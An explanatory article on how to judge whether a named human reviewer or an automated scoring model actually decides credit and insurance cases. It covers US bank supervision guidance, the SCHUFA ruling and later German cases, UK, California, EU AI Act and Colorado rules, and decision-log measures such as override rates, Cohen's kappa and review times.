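# Human delegation to automated scoring models in regulated lending and insurance decisions

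## How a scored application becomes a decision

Lenders and insurers use scoring models to help decide who gets credit or cover, at what price, and which claims to pay. A scoring model is a statistical or machine-learning system that turns data about an applicant or claim into a number or recommendation. The number may be the estimated chance that a borrower will fall behind on payments or that a claim is fraudulent. The major credit card issuers use these models to decide most applications.

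Firms often describe the model as an adviser and maintain that a person makes the decision. The case file may seem to support this, because it names an underwriter, loan officer, claims handler or medical director recorded as reviewing the case. That person may have studied the file and reached a view, or may have simply confirmed whatever the model recommended. When a file records a person as deciding but the model's output in practice settles the outcome, the arrangement is de facto delegation. To determine whether the named reviewer made the decision, an examiner, auditor or litigator has to establish where in the process people act and what they can see when they do.

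### One credit card application

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, describes the usual sequence in *Credit Card Lending* (2021), a handbook for bank examiners. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another federal bank supervisor, covers the same material in its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024). The manual's chapters are still dated March 2007, but the FDIC directs examiners of card banks to it as their primary reference. In April 2026, the OCC rescinded the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring that its card handbook cites, in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

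Suppose a woman applies for a credit card on a bank's website. Her answers go straight into the bank's application system, though an analyst might have typed them in if she had mailed a paper form. The system then obtains her credit bureau report, a history of her borrowing and repayment kept by a company such as Equifax, Experian or TransUnion.

The bank applies eligibility rules alongside the score. For example, a bankruptcy on an applicant's credit report can count against her separately from its effect on the score. The bank must also consider whether she can afford the minimum payments, given her income or assets and her existing debts. According to the OCC, most issuers do this check last, and the income figure may come from a statistical estimate.

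Then the system computes a score. In a traditional scorecard, the modeler assigns points to each possible answer to a set of questions, such as how long the applicant has lived at her address or how she has handled past credit (FDIC, 2024). The system adds up the points. Bureau scores, which use only the data in the credit report, run from 300 to 850, and a higher number means lower risk. A bank may also compute an application score, which adds information from her application form. Some banks now use machine-learning methods, which have no table of points for a person to read. One card product can have several scorecards. The OCC gives an example with seven, including one for people with little credit history and three for people with past delinquencies.

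The system compares her score with the bank's cutoff. If the cutoff is 660, the system recommends approval for scores of 660 or above and decline for lower scores. Most large lenders' systems automatically approve high scores and decline low ones, but refer borderline cases to an underwriter instead of deciding them. The OCC calls this a "gray zone" strategy. If this bank's gray zone runs from 640 to 679, the system approves an application that scores 720, declines one that scores 600, and refers one that scores 655.

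Some other banks decide every application by score alone. Small banks with few applications tend to treat the score as one input among many in an underwriter's assessment. A bank may also use scores only to route files between junior and senior underwriters. A bank could truthfully claim "human review" under several of these arrangements, though the person decides much more in some than in others. At the major card issuers, only a small segment of applications reaches judgmental underwriting, the trade's term for a manual review under the bank's written guidelines.

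If our applicant scores 655 and the underwriter approves her, the decision is an override, meaning a final outcome that differs from the model's recommendation. Approving an application below the cutoff is a low-side override, and declining one above it is a high-side override. The FDIC also sorts overrides by cause. An informational override is based on a fact the score left out, and an intuitional override is based on someone's judgment. A policy override applies management's special rule for a certain type of application, so it can occur without anyone evaluating the individual case.

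The bank's system records all this in a decision log. A full log is a time-stamped record of the inputs, the score, the recommendation, who opened the case, what they did and the outcome. The score comes with reason codes, which identify the factors that lowered it.

If the bank declines her, it has taken an adverse action, which is a refusal or worsening of credit or insurance that triggers a legal duty to notify the person. According to *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, the bank generally has 30 days from receiving her completed application to send an adverse-action notice that either gives the specific reasons for the refusal or tells her that she may ask for them. If the bank used a credit score, it must also disclose the key factors that hurt the score.

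### The same chain in insurance

An insurer also gathers data, applies rules, runs a model and acts on the output or passes the file to a person. In underwriting, the insurer decides whether to accept a customer and in which risk class. In pricing, it sets the premium, and in claims review, it decides whether to pay and how much.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, sent a survey to 179 life insurers in 2023. The NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* lists automated approval or denial, non-automated approval or denial, and assignment to a risk class as separate categories. Fewer than half of the companies reported applying AI or machine learning to life insurance.

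Pricing often involves no individual case for a person to review. A model converts an insurance credit score or a record of driving behavior into a rating factor, the insurer uses that factor to calculate the premium, and customers with the same characteristics get the same quote. The insurer may still have to send a notice, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires notices for some insurance decisions.

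Claims tools more directly affect what a particular person is paid. The NAIC has told New York legislators that insurers use them to help determine settlement amounts, assess damage, summarize documents and detect fraud. In health insurance, tools also affect prior authorization, the insurer's agreement to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) summarized answers from 93 health insurers. For individual plans, 52 companies used or were exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, and 9 to deny them. These counts include companies that were only exploring AI, and the survey's definition of AI included older statistical methods. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026) reports that 84 percent of the companies surveyed were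 already using AI, counting all functions.

If an insurer automates only approvals and sends every other request to its staff, every denial will have a person's name on it. A reader of the file cannot tell from the name whether that person reviewed the request carefully or treated the lack of an automatic approval as sufficient reason to deny it. Reviewers show deference when they adopt the model's recommendation but would have decided otherwise without seeing it. Detecting deference usually requires a comparison with blind review, in which the person records a judgment before seeing, or without seeing, the model's output.

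Some insurance tools match claims against rules or forecast need instead of producing a score in the narrow sense. A rule-matching system might check whether the diagnosis on a claim appears on a list of diagnoses that justify the procedure, and return a match or a mismatch. A forecasting tool might estimate how many days of nursing care a patient will require, which the insurer then compares with the days requested. Neither tool needs a cutoff score, but the list entry or the forecast number of days serves the same purpose, since it is the point at which the recommended outcome changes. Everyday labels don't reliably show which kind of tool a firm has. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) found that staff at German banks called their recommendation system "AI", while managers explained that it ran on fixed rules.

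### Setting the policy and judging the case

People act at many points in these chains, but only at some of them does anyone have a particular applicant or claim in view.

| Point in the chain | Who usually acts | Individual case in view? | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the policy and eligibility rules | Management | No | Policy documents and their revisions |
| Building or choosing the model | In-house modelers or a vendor | No | Model documentation, validation reports |
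| Setting the cutoff | Management, often through its risk staff | No | Dated log of cutoff changes |
| Choosing which cases to refer | Management, often through its risk staff | No | Referral rules, system settings |
| Entering the data | Applicant, branch staff or analyst | Yes, but usually without judging it | The application |
| Reviewing a case | Reviewer | Yes | Decision log, reviewer's notes |
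| Hearing an appeal | Appeals staff or an outside reviewer | Yes | Appeal file |

For an applicant who scores 600 at the bank described above, people have done everything in the first four rows, but no one has judged her case. The bank can fairly say that its managers are responsible for the rule that declined her, but not that a person considered her application.

An example from the OCC shows how much a policy choice alone can change lending decisions. In it, 2,500 hypothetical borrowers are spread evenly over a grid of two scores, one from the bank's own model and one from a credit bureau. With a cutoff of 200 on its own score, the bank would approve 1,500 of them, and 5.7 percent of those would fall behind on payments. If the bank also used the bureau score to replace riskier borrowers with safer ones, it could approve the same number and lower that rate to 5.1 percent. Based on the grid's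 figures, managers who adopt this policy would decline 300 borrowers who would have been approved and approve 300 who would have been declined, without reviewing any of the 600 individually.

The law sometimes leaves little room for a fresh judgment. The FDIC explains that if a bank has sent out preapproved card offers using a predetermined cutoff score of 700, it must still give credit to a customer whose score has since dropped from 780 to 704, but most likely doesn't have to if the score has dropped to 695.

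Bankers tend not to distinguish between the two senses of deciding. Züger and colleagues interviewed 19 experts on German consumer lending, ten of them employees of lenders, and one credit risk specialist insisted that "people make the decisions." In the process the researchers describe, management writes the rules and the system shows a green, yellow or red light. Green means that front-office staff should generally approve the loan, and red means that they should reject it. Yellow sends the case to a risk analyst, who looks at further criteria and can decide largely independently of the system. Staff can also have a case processed by hand. One interviewee recalled an employee suggesting this for a home loan to parents on parental leave because their situation did not fit the standard route.

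This is good evidence that people at these banks can decide individual cases, but weaker evidence that they usually do, because the study relied on interviews, a roundtable and desk research and did not measure how often staff departed from a red or green light. The term "override" also leaves out some independent decisions. When the light is yellow, the system gives no recommendation, so there is nothing for the analyst to override.

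An appeal has a person review the case after the decision, but few people appeal. In *Model act on insurer's use of AI*, a presentation for the American Medical Association, Carroll (2025) cited figures from the health research organization KFF on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance program that mainly serves older people. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of prior authorization denials, and 81.7 percent of those appeals succeeded. People probably appeal their stronger cases, so the success rate doesn't measure how many denials were wrong overall. For the nearly nine in ten denials that weren't appealed, any human judgment had to come at the first review.

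### Who holds which record

The applicant has the least information. She has her own copy of the application, the notice, and any letters, and she can request a credit report from the bureau. She ordinarily doesn't see the decision log or the cutoff.

The lender or insurer holds most of the evidence about the case and the policy. A bank's case records typically include the application, proof of identity, the bureau report or score, the decision log and a copy of the notice. The bank should also keep a chronology log, a dated list of events such as cutoff changes and new scorecards. Comparing the two logs shows which cutoff applied on the day of the decision and whether someone changed it shortly before. Creditors generally have to keep application records for only 25 months after notifying the applicant, or 12 months for business credit.

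If the firm bought its model, the vendor may be the only party with the model internals (the variables, weights, code and training data). The FDIC notes that vendors are sometimes unwilling to share formulas or code even with the bank that uses the model, and typically supply validation reports by independent parties instead. The bank will usually still have query access, meaning it can submit inputs and see the outputs.

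Regulators have only the information they request. FDIC examiners test selected parts of a bank's own validation work rather than validating models themselves. For insurers, the NAIC's draft examination tool, *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluation*, includes questions about who developed each high-risk model and whether it automates, augments or supports decisions. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the association is widening its pilot program. If an insurer answers that a model supports decisions, an examiner would still have to check that description against the case files. The NAIC's earlier life insurance survey cannot replace those files, because the states that ran it agreed not to use the answers to judge any company's compliance with the law.

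## What counts as the model having decided

Legislators and courts have set different standards for assessing these records. Under EU data protection law, whether the model decided depends mainly on how heavily the lender relied on its score. Regulators in the United Kingdom and California look at what the human reviewer could do and did. US credit law requires the lender to give the true reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a model made it. The same file can therefore count as a human decision in one jurisdiction and an automated one in another.

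### The SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A firm may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. On a literal reading, a bank could avoid the article by having an employee confirm each refusal.

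The leading case began with a German woman whom the court documents call OQ. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, she applied in July 2018 for a €5,000 loan from TeamBank's EasyCredit service. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, sent the bank a score of 85.96 percent, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk," and the bank turned her down. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its methods in broad terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to intervene. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

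The CJEU held in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The judges rejected SCHUFA's version of the claim that the model only advises, which was that the company running the model had made no lending decision and the bank that made the decision had not calculated the score.

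The judges reached this result by applying the conditions in Article 22. There must be a decision, and they read that word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The decision must be solely automated, as SCHUFA's calculation was. It must also affect the person significantly, and the judges relied here on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans "in almost all cases." They also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally could not give her one because it lacked the information.

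The CJEU treated the score as the decision, so it did not have to ask whether anyone at the bank had read the file. Under this approach, a loan officer's work matters only if it shows that the bank gave the score less weight.

The ruling is much less help in proving how heavily a lender relies on a score. The European judges took "in almost all cases" from the Wiesbaden court's description of lending practice, without examining any lending data, and "draws strongly" from the question that court had asked them. They held that Article 22 covers a score if the lender relies on it to that extent. They did not say what share of low-scoring applicants a bank must refuse before Article 22 applies, which applications to count, or who has to prove the lender's reliance. They also described the score as playing a "determining role," which sounds stricter than "draws strongly."

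A refusal rate can overstate the score's influence. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Many of them may also have had too little income, so the bank would have refused them whatever their score. A better method is to compare refusal rates among applicants with similar incomes and debts whose scores fall just above and just below the cutoff.

### Proof in the German courts

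German courts then disagreed about what a claimant must show. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a review on a legal blog, describes a split between trial and appeal courts. The regional court in Bamberg inferred a determining role from the commercial use of scores and from letters from banks, and awarded the claimant €1,000. The court in Leipzig considered an abstract risk of such influence enough.

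In *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that a firm that pays for scores lets them decisively influence its decisions, unless SCHUFA can show otherwise. The court thought it highly unusual in automated mass lending for a bad SCHUFA score not to lead to refusal, but accepted that other factors could matter more for large loans. It awarded €3,000 to the claimant, who had evidence of specific refusals.

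Appeal courts demanded more of claimants. In *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025), OLG Nürnberg, the appeal court in Nuremberg, put the burden of proof on the claimant and held that the bureau had no duty to supply the missing details. It also asked whether the contract concerned an important area of the claimant's life and whether she could have obtained the service elsewhere, even on much worse terms. In *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), OLG München, the Munich appeal court, similarly required a claimant seeking an injunction to show a decision that rested decisively on the score.

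The appeal judges pointed out that German law also obliges banks to consider income, collateral and assets. That is a fair reason not to presume that the score settles everything, but a legal duty doesn't show what a particular bank did. The Bayreuth presumption has a weakness too, because paying for a score shows that a firm finds it useful, but not that it settled one person's application. The strict rule also leaves claimants in an awkward position. They had sued only SCHUFA, PayTechLaw notes, while the bank holds the decision log that could prove their case.

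The Wiesbaden court had better evidence when OQ's case returned to it. TeamBank had confirmed to the regulator that it requested the SCHUFA score for every application and used it at several stages. It also used a scorecard that SCHUFA had tailored to EasyCredit, a product that attracts riskier borrowers. The bank argued that the score was one of many factors, including income and existing debts, but on November 19, 2025, the judges found that it relied on the score heavily enough for Article 22 to apply, PPC Land reports. They reasoned that if a lender needs a special model because the standard one predicts too poorly, it must give the results substantial weight.

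This is good evidence of how TeamBank processed applications in general, but weaker evidence that the score alone decided OQ's application. She had no negative payment entries and had kept up payments on a mortgage, so it is hard to see what else counted against her. Still, only the bank's own record of the case could rule out other reasons. The court allowed an appeal.

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, considered the issue on October 21, 2026, in four cases about access to information. SCHUFA had already given the claimants tables of their scores, rating grades and the types of data used, according to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), but they wanted to know how the scores were calculated. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) explains that whether they can find out depends on whether the company receiving the score relies decisively on it when deciding on a contract.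 The judges sent all four cases back for rehearing, which, according to *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (n-tv, 2026), will take place in Dresden.

Under the ruling, SCHUFA does not have to disclose anything more for now, but the court strengthened consumers' position on proof, according to Hesse (2026) in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*. Schebitz nonetheless sees higher hurdles for consumers. The Nuremberg and Munich orders predate this ruling, so an assessor should check what they say about the burden of proof against the new judgment before relying on it. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has also adopted the "determining role" test. In a June 2026 ruling on a right-of-access claim, it overturned a lower court's decision from November 2025.

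### Germany's new scoring law

German legislators have since changed the legal consequences of finding that a model made the decision. Parliament passed a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act on April 17, 2026, as the law firm Noerr reported in *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026). The section took effect on November 20. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) contains the text and the reasons for it.

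Section 37a creates an exception to Article 22 for scores that firms use to decide on contracts, including a bureau's scores for ability and willingness to pay. Firms that rely on the exception cannot build such scores from health or other sensitive data, or from a person's age, sex, name, address, social media use or bank account transactions. On request, whoever produces a score must disclose the data and criteria used, the weight of the most influential ones, how informative the score is, and who received it, and must keep this information for a year.

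A person can also challenge a decision that rests on a score and have a human decide. This creates a new record for an assessor to examine. The committee's cost estimate is based on 20,000 challenges a year at 15 minutes each, including gathering data and writing a reply, which would leave little time to reconsider a complicated application.

The dispute over "draws strongly" presumably continues for scores produced before November 20. It could also return for later scores, because the CJEU held that a national exception must meet the GDPR's other requirements. PayTechLaw considered it an open question whether the provision would meet them when it was still a proposal.

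### What the reviewer could do

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on February 5, 2026, and do not apply to earlier decisions. According to Chambers' *What did the UK mean by smart data use*, a decision is solely automated under Article 22A if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. An assessor must also consider how far profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, contributed to the outcome.

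Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards." A lender may now generally automate a refusal, but it must then inform the applicant, let her make her case, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to health data, which matters most to life and health insurers. Financial firms have no general exemption.

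This test depends mostly on what counts as "meaningful." The ICO published draft guidance on March 31, 2026, and took comments until May 29, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. For job applications, Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

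If the same approach governs lending, a successful appeal does not prove that a person took part in the original refusal. Naming a clerk who can release a decline letter but cannot stop it does not prove this either. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that firms' practice on human involvement is inconsistent.

California's privacy agency has written a more detailed test. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyzes it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses already using such technology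 have until January 1, 2027, to comply with this part.

The California test applies to fewer lending and insurance decisions than its wording suggests. It covers lending but not insurance. The underlying privacy statute also exempts personal information that financial institutions handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, along with many uses of credit reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Much ordinary consumer lending by banks therefore falls outside the rules. An examiner can still use the test, because each part concerns something a firm can document.

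These tests and the SCHUFA test can lead to different results on the same facts. For example, a bank might refuse almost every low scorer even though its underwriter reads every referred file, understands the score and is free to depart from it. Her review may well satisfy the UK and California requirements, but the bank may also be drawing strongly on the score, which would bring the bureau's calculation under Article 22.

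### Rules that apply whoever decided

The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk according to its intended use. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, except in systems that detect financial fraud. It also includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not pricing for car and home insurance.

A company can normally argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. It cannot argue this if the system profiles people, and credit scoring is profiling, as all sides accepted in the SCHUFA case. A lender therefore cannot take its scoring model outside the Act by assigning a person to make the final decision. The lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

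The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to no later than December 2, 2027, for credit scoring and insurance pricing. An assessor should confirm the date in the amended text before treating the duties as binding on a particular decision.

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, by contrast, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her specific and accurate reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. A lender that automates every refusal can comply fully. A lender would break the law if its notice listed factors its underwriter had not used, even if she had studied the file for an hour.

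Colorado's 2024 AI act, as originally passed, covered systems that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, certain important decisions, including those on lending and insurance. A substantial factor had to assist in making the decision and be capable of altering its outcome. The act treated banks as compliant if they were subject to examination under equivalent rules, and insurers if they were subject to the state's own insurance law on algorithms. In August 2025 legislators moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, to allow time for a rewrite. Which version applies, if any, depends on the date of the decision. The original definition is still a useful template because it depends on whether the system's output could have changed the decision.

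| Standard | What an assessor has to establish | Records most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | The lender relied strongly on the score | Lending policy; outcomes for similar applicants on either side of the cutoff |
| UK Article 22A | A person took a meaningful part in the decision | Times of review and outcome; system permissions |
| California rules | The reviewer understood the output, weighed other relevant information and could change the result | Training records; list of documents opened; system permissions |
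| US credit law | The stated reasons match the factors the lender used | Reason codes; reviewer's notes; the notice |
| Colorado's 2024 act, as passed | The output assisted the decision and could have altered it | Decision rules; results with a different score |

### A working test

An assessor can ask two questions to judge who decided a case without tying the answer to one jurisdiction. The first, the score test, is whether the outcome would have changed if the score had been different and the rest of the file had stayed the same. The second, the reviewer test, is whether it would have changed without the reviewer.

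Both tests need a fixed point of comparison. The score test can sensibly use the nearest score at which the model's recommendation changes, and the reviewer test can use what the system does when nobody acts. If the case would stay pending until someone acts, the assessor can instead compare the outcome with the model's recommendation.

Suppose a credit union's model scores a car loan applicant at 610, below the cutoff of 640, and recommends declining the loan. A loan officer opens the file and confirms the decline. Her record shows that she routinely approves very similar applicants when the model recommends approval. She would probably have approved this loan at a score of 640, and the credit union would have declined it at 610 without her, so this is de facto delegation.

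The underwriter makes the decision about the credit card applicant whose score of 655 put her in the bank's gray zone, just below the cutoff of 660. He confirms that she has started a better-paid job and approves her. If she had scored 660, the model would have recommended approval and he would still have approved her, so the answer to the score test is no. If the bank had followed the model's recommendation without him, it would have declined her, so the answer to the reviewer test is yes.

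The answers depend on the score used for comparison. If she had scored 639, just below the gray zone, the system would have declined her before any underwriter saw the file. On that comparison, the answer to both questions is yes, and the underwriter shares responsibility with the managers who decided which scores to refer to underwriters.

In a life insurance case, a model recommends declining an applicant. The medical director reads the file and finds an untreated heart condition for which the insurer's written guidelines require a decline at any score. The outcome would have been the same with a different score or without the director. The score and the medical evidence were each enough to produce it, so the two tests cannot establish who decided. An assessor would have to find out whether the director relied on the medical evidence or followed the recommendation.

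Files do not directly record what would have happened under other conditions. Querying the model can show how its recommendation would have changed, but evidence of how the reviewer would have responded to it has to come from comparable cases or blind review.

One objection to the reviewer test is that a reviewer can fail it while doing her job well. If the model's output is correct and she agrees with it for sound reasons, her absence would have changed nothing, so she fails. A firm that improves its model will therefore make its reviewers look worse on this test.

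The objection is correct about single cases, so a "no" on the reviewer test should never establish de facto delegation by itself. The score test helps distinguish reviewers who agree with the model for their own reasons from those who follow its score. Only the first group, which includes the medical director, would usually have reached the same outcome with a different score.

Cases remain hard when a careful underwriter treats a well-tested score as strong evidence and lets it tip a borderline application. She thought about the case, but she would have decided differently with a different score. The score therefore settled the outcome, though this is no criticism of her. She might satisfy California's test for human involvement while her bank meets the SCHUFA test for strong reliance.

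Suppose a model makes the wrong recommendation in 5 of 100 files. An ideal reviewer would correct those five and agree with the other 95, while a reviewer who approves everything would agree with all 100. An auditor who draws ten files at random has about a 58 percent chance of missing all five files in which the reviewers differ. To tell the two reviewers apart, the auditor has to look for files in which the model was wrong and see what each reviewer did.

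## What the decision log shows

An assessor has to compare cases to apply the score test or the reviewer test, and most of the evidence for this is in the decision log. A complete log can show how many applicants were never considered by a person and how often reviewers changed an outcome. It is weaker evidence of why reviewers agreed with the model.

### The fields an assessor needs

| Field | Use | Gap to check for |
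|---|---|---|
| Model version and cutoff | Reconstruct the recommendation as it stood that day | Only the current version is on file |
| Inputs and every score | Find entries that someone changed before rescoring | System keeps only the last score |
| Recommendation | Identify overrides | Log holds the score alone |
| Time the score appeared | Establish whether the reviewer could have formed a view first | No entry at all |
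| Documents opened | Check what the reviewer could have relied on | Documents sit in a separate system |
| Time on the case | Compare with the length of the file | Breaks count as review time |
| Reviewer | Compare members of staff | Shared or default user name |
| Outcome and its time | Put the review and the decision in order | Nightly posting time replaces the real one |
| Override reason | Separate judgments from policy rules | One catch-all code |
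| Later changes | Detect edits made after a complaint | New entry overwrites the old |

The log needs a separate field for the model's recommendation because an assessor can't always infer it from the score. Some card issuers use two scores, each with its own cutoff, and the FDIC notes that an applicant who passes one and fails the other falls into a gray area. If the log holds only the applicant's two scores, nobody can tell whether an approval was an override.

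The fields most likely to be missing from a decision log are when an underwriter first saw the score and which documents she opened, because a bank can process applications without recording them. These fields also bear most directly on whether she formed her own view. Weak tracking is an old problem; the OCC (1997) reported in its now-rescinded bulletin on credit scoring that examiners had found information systems too deficient for banks to monitor their models properly.

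Later changes can also make a complete log unreliable. Banks often attach a code to loans they approve as exceptions to policy, to track how those loans perform. The FDIC tells examiners to look at how a bank removes or changes these codes, because removals and changes can skew the tracking.

Retention rules cover the application file better than they cover activity on a reviewer's screen. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US creditors to keep the application, any other recorded information they used to evaluate it, and the notice of the decision with its reasons. A creditor that knows it is under investigation must keep these records until the matter ends, even if the usual period has passed. The score and the underwriter's notes clearly count as information used in the evaluation. A record of how long the underwriter had the file open arguably doesn't,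 because the underwriter didn't use it in the evaluation.

The EU AI Act sets a minimum retention period of six months for system logs. A lender that deleted its activity data after that time could not show how long a review took if the applicant complained a year later. Rules for insurance files vary by state and by type of record. An assessor should therefore start by asking the firm to preserve activity data, before requesting individual files.

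### Ten thousand applications

Suppose a bank's log for one quarter contains 10,000 credit card applications. The system approves 5,500 and declines 3,000 automatically, and refers the other 1,500 to underwriters with a recommendation. The underwriters reverse 27 of the model's recommended declines and 18 of its recommended approvals.

| Referred applications | Underwriter declined | Underwriter approved | Total |
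|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommended decline | 873 | 27 | 900 |
| Model recommended approval | 18 | 582 | 600 |
| Total | 891 | 609 | 1,500 |

These counts are enough to calculate the main measures of how much the reviewers changed.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases no person saw | Cases with no reviewer ÷ all cases | 8,500 ÷ 10,000 = 85% |
| Override rate on referrals | Overrides ÷ referrals | 45 ÷ 1,500 = 3.0% |
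| Low-side rate on referrals | Recommended declines reversed ÷ recommended declines referred | 27 ÷ 900 = 3.0% |
| High-side rate on referrals | Recommended approvals reversed ÷ recommended approvals referred | 18 ÷ 600 = 3.0% |
| Overall override rate, FDIC | Overrides ÷ all applicants | 45 ÷ 10,000 = 0.45% |
| Low-side rate, FDIC | Approvals below the cutoff ÷ all applicants below it | 27 ÷ 3,900 = 0.69% |
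| High-side rate, FDIC | Denials above the cutoff ÷ all applicants above it | 18 ÷ 6,100 = 0.30% |
| Match with the model | Outcomes that follow the model ÷ all outcomes | 9,955 ÷ 10,000 = 99.55% |

To count the cases no person saw, an assessor should look for evidence that someone opened the file before the outcome. A name in the reviewer field is not enough, because a system can fill it in by default. Calculating the share of unseen cases separately for declined applicants is also useful, because they are the most likely to ask who decided. This bank declined 3,891 people, and no underwriter saw the applications of 3,000 of them, or 77 percent.

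The FDIC formulas give much lower override rates because their denominators include applications that the system decided automatically. They suit a supervisor who wants to know how far a bank has departed from its cutoff. For a finding about reviewers, the better denominator is the number of cases that a reviewer could have overridden.

Overrides of recommended approvals and overrides of recommended declines need separate rates because they affect applicants differently, and a combined rate of 3 percent could consist entirely of either kind. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender whose system puts a yellow flag on uncertain predictions so that a person will look more closely. If the person then refuses someone the model would have approved, members of protected groups can end up worse off than under the model alone. Overriding a recommended decline is more likely to help an applicant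 from a group on which the model had little data, because the lender can supply context the model lacked.

Some agreement would occur even if the underwriters' decisions had nothing to do with the model's. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The underwriters followed the model's recommendation in 1,455 of 1,500 referrals, an observed agreement of 0.970. The model recommended declining 60 percent of these cases, and the underwriters declined 59.4 percent. If the two sets of decisions were unrelated, both would decline 0.60 × 0.594 of the cases and both would approve 0.40 × 0.406, for an expected agreement of 0.519. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no greater than chance would produce and 1 when it is complete, is therefore (0.970 − 0.519) ÷ (1 − 0.519), or about 0.94.

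A kappa of 0.94 is too high for the underwriters' agreement with the model to be coincidence, but it does not establish that they deferred to it. Calculating kappa for all 10,000 applications would raise it to 0.99, but that figure would be useless as evidence about the underwriters, because the other 8,500 outcomes match the model only because the system carried out its recommendation.

Trends over time have a similar weakness. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examined commercial loan ratings, where a scorecard gives a preliminary rating and a manager sets the final one. The final ratings differed substantially from the scorecard's, but managers seem to have used less discretion over the years. The researchers suggest that either the scorecards improved or banks came to rely on them more. Fairly simple machine-learning methods could also reproduce the managers' choices with more than 95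 percent accuracy, so a reviewer can often depart from the firm's model and still be highly predictable.

For an insurance tool that forecasts days of nursing care, the assessor can count how often the insurer approves exactly the forecast number of days and how often it approves more or fewer.

### Time, batches and differences between reviewers

If the log records which documents a reviewer opened, an assessor can calculate an implied reading speed:

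Reading speed = words in the documents opened ÷ minutes of activity on the case

A reviewer who spends 90 seconds on a 4,800-word file can't have read all of it, because she would have to read 3,200 words a minute and most adults read about 240. But she may not have needed to read it all if the only open question was whether a pay slip matched the stated income. It is fairer to compare her time with the time needed to read the pages that the firm's guidelines required her to check. If those pages contain 1,200 words, a careful reading would take about five minutes.

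An average review time can hide very short reviews. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each of nine files and 27 minutes on a tenth averages three minutes a file, but her median of 20 seconds describes her work much better. The best-known average review time is 1.2 seconds a claim, for doctors at the health insurer Cigna. A long review time is by itself weak evidence of careful review, since a file may stay open while the reviewer does something else.

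Batch approval means finalizing many cases at once, and the term covers denials too. An assessor can measure it for each reviewer:

Batch share = outcomes recorded within five seconds of the same reviewer's previous outcome ÷ all outcomes that reviewer recorded

The five-second limit is arbitrary, so it makes sense to try several. A log might contain 40 declines by one claims handler, all timestamped to the same second. This shows that he submitted them together, but he might have studied each file earlier that day. If the record of documents opened shows that he opened none of the 40 files, the log contains no sign that he considered any of them individually.

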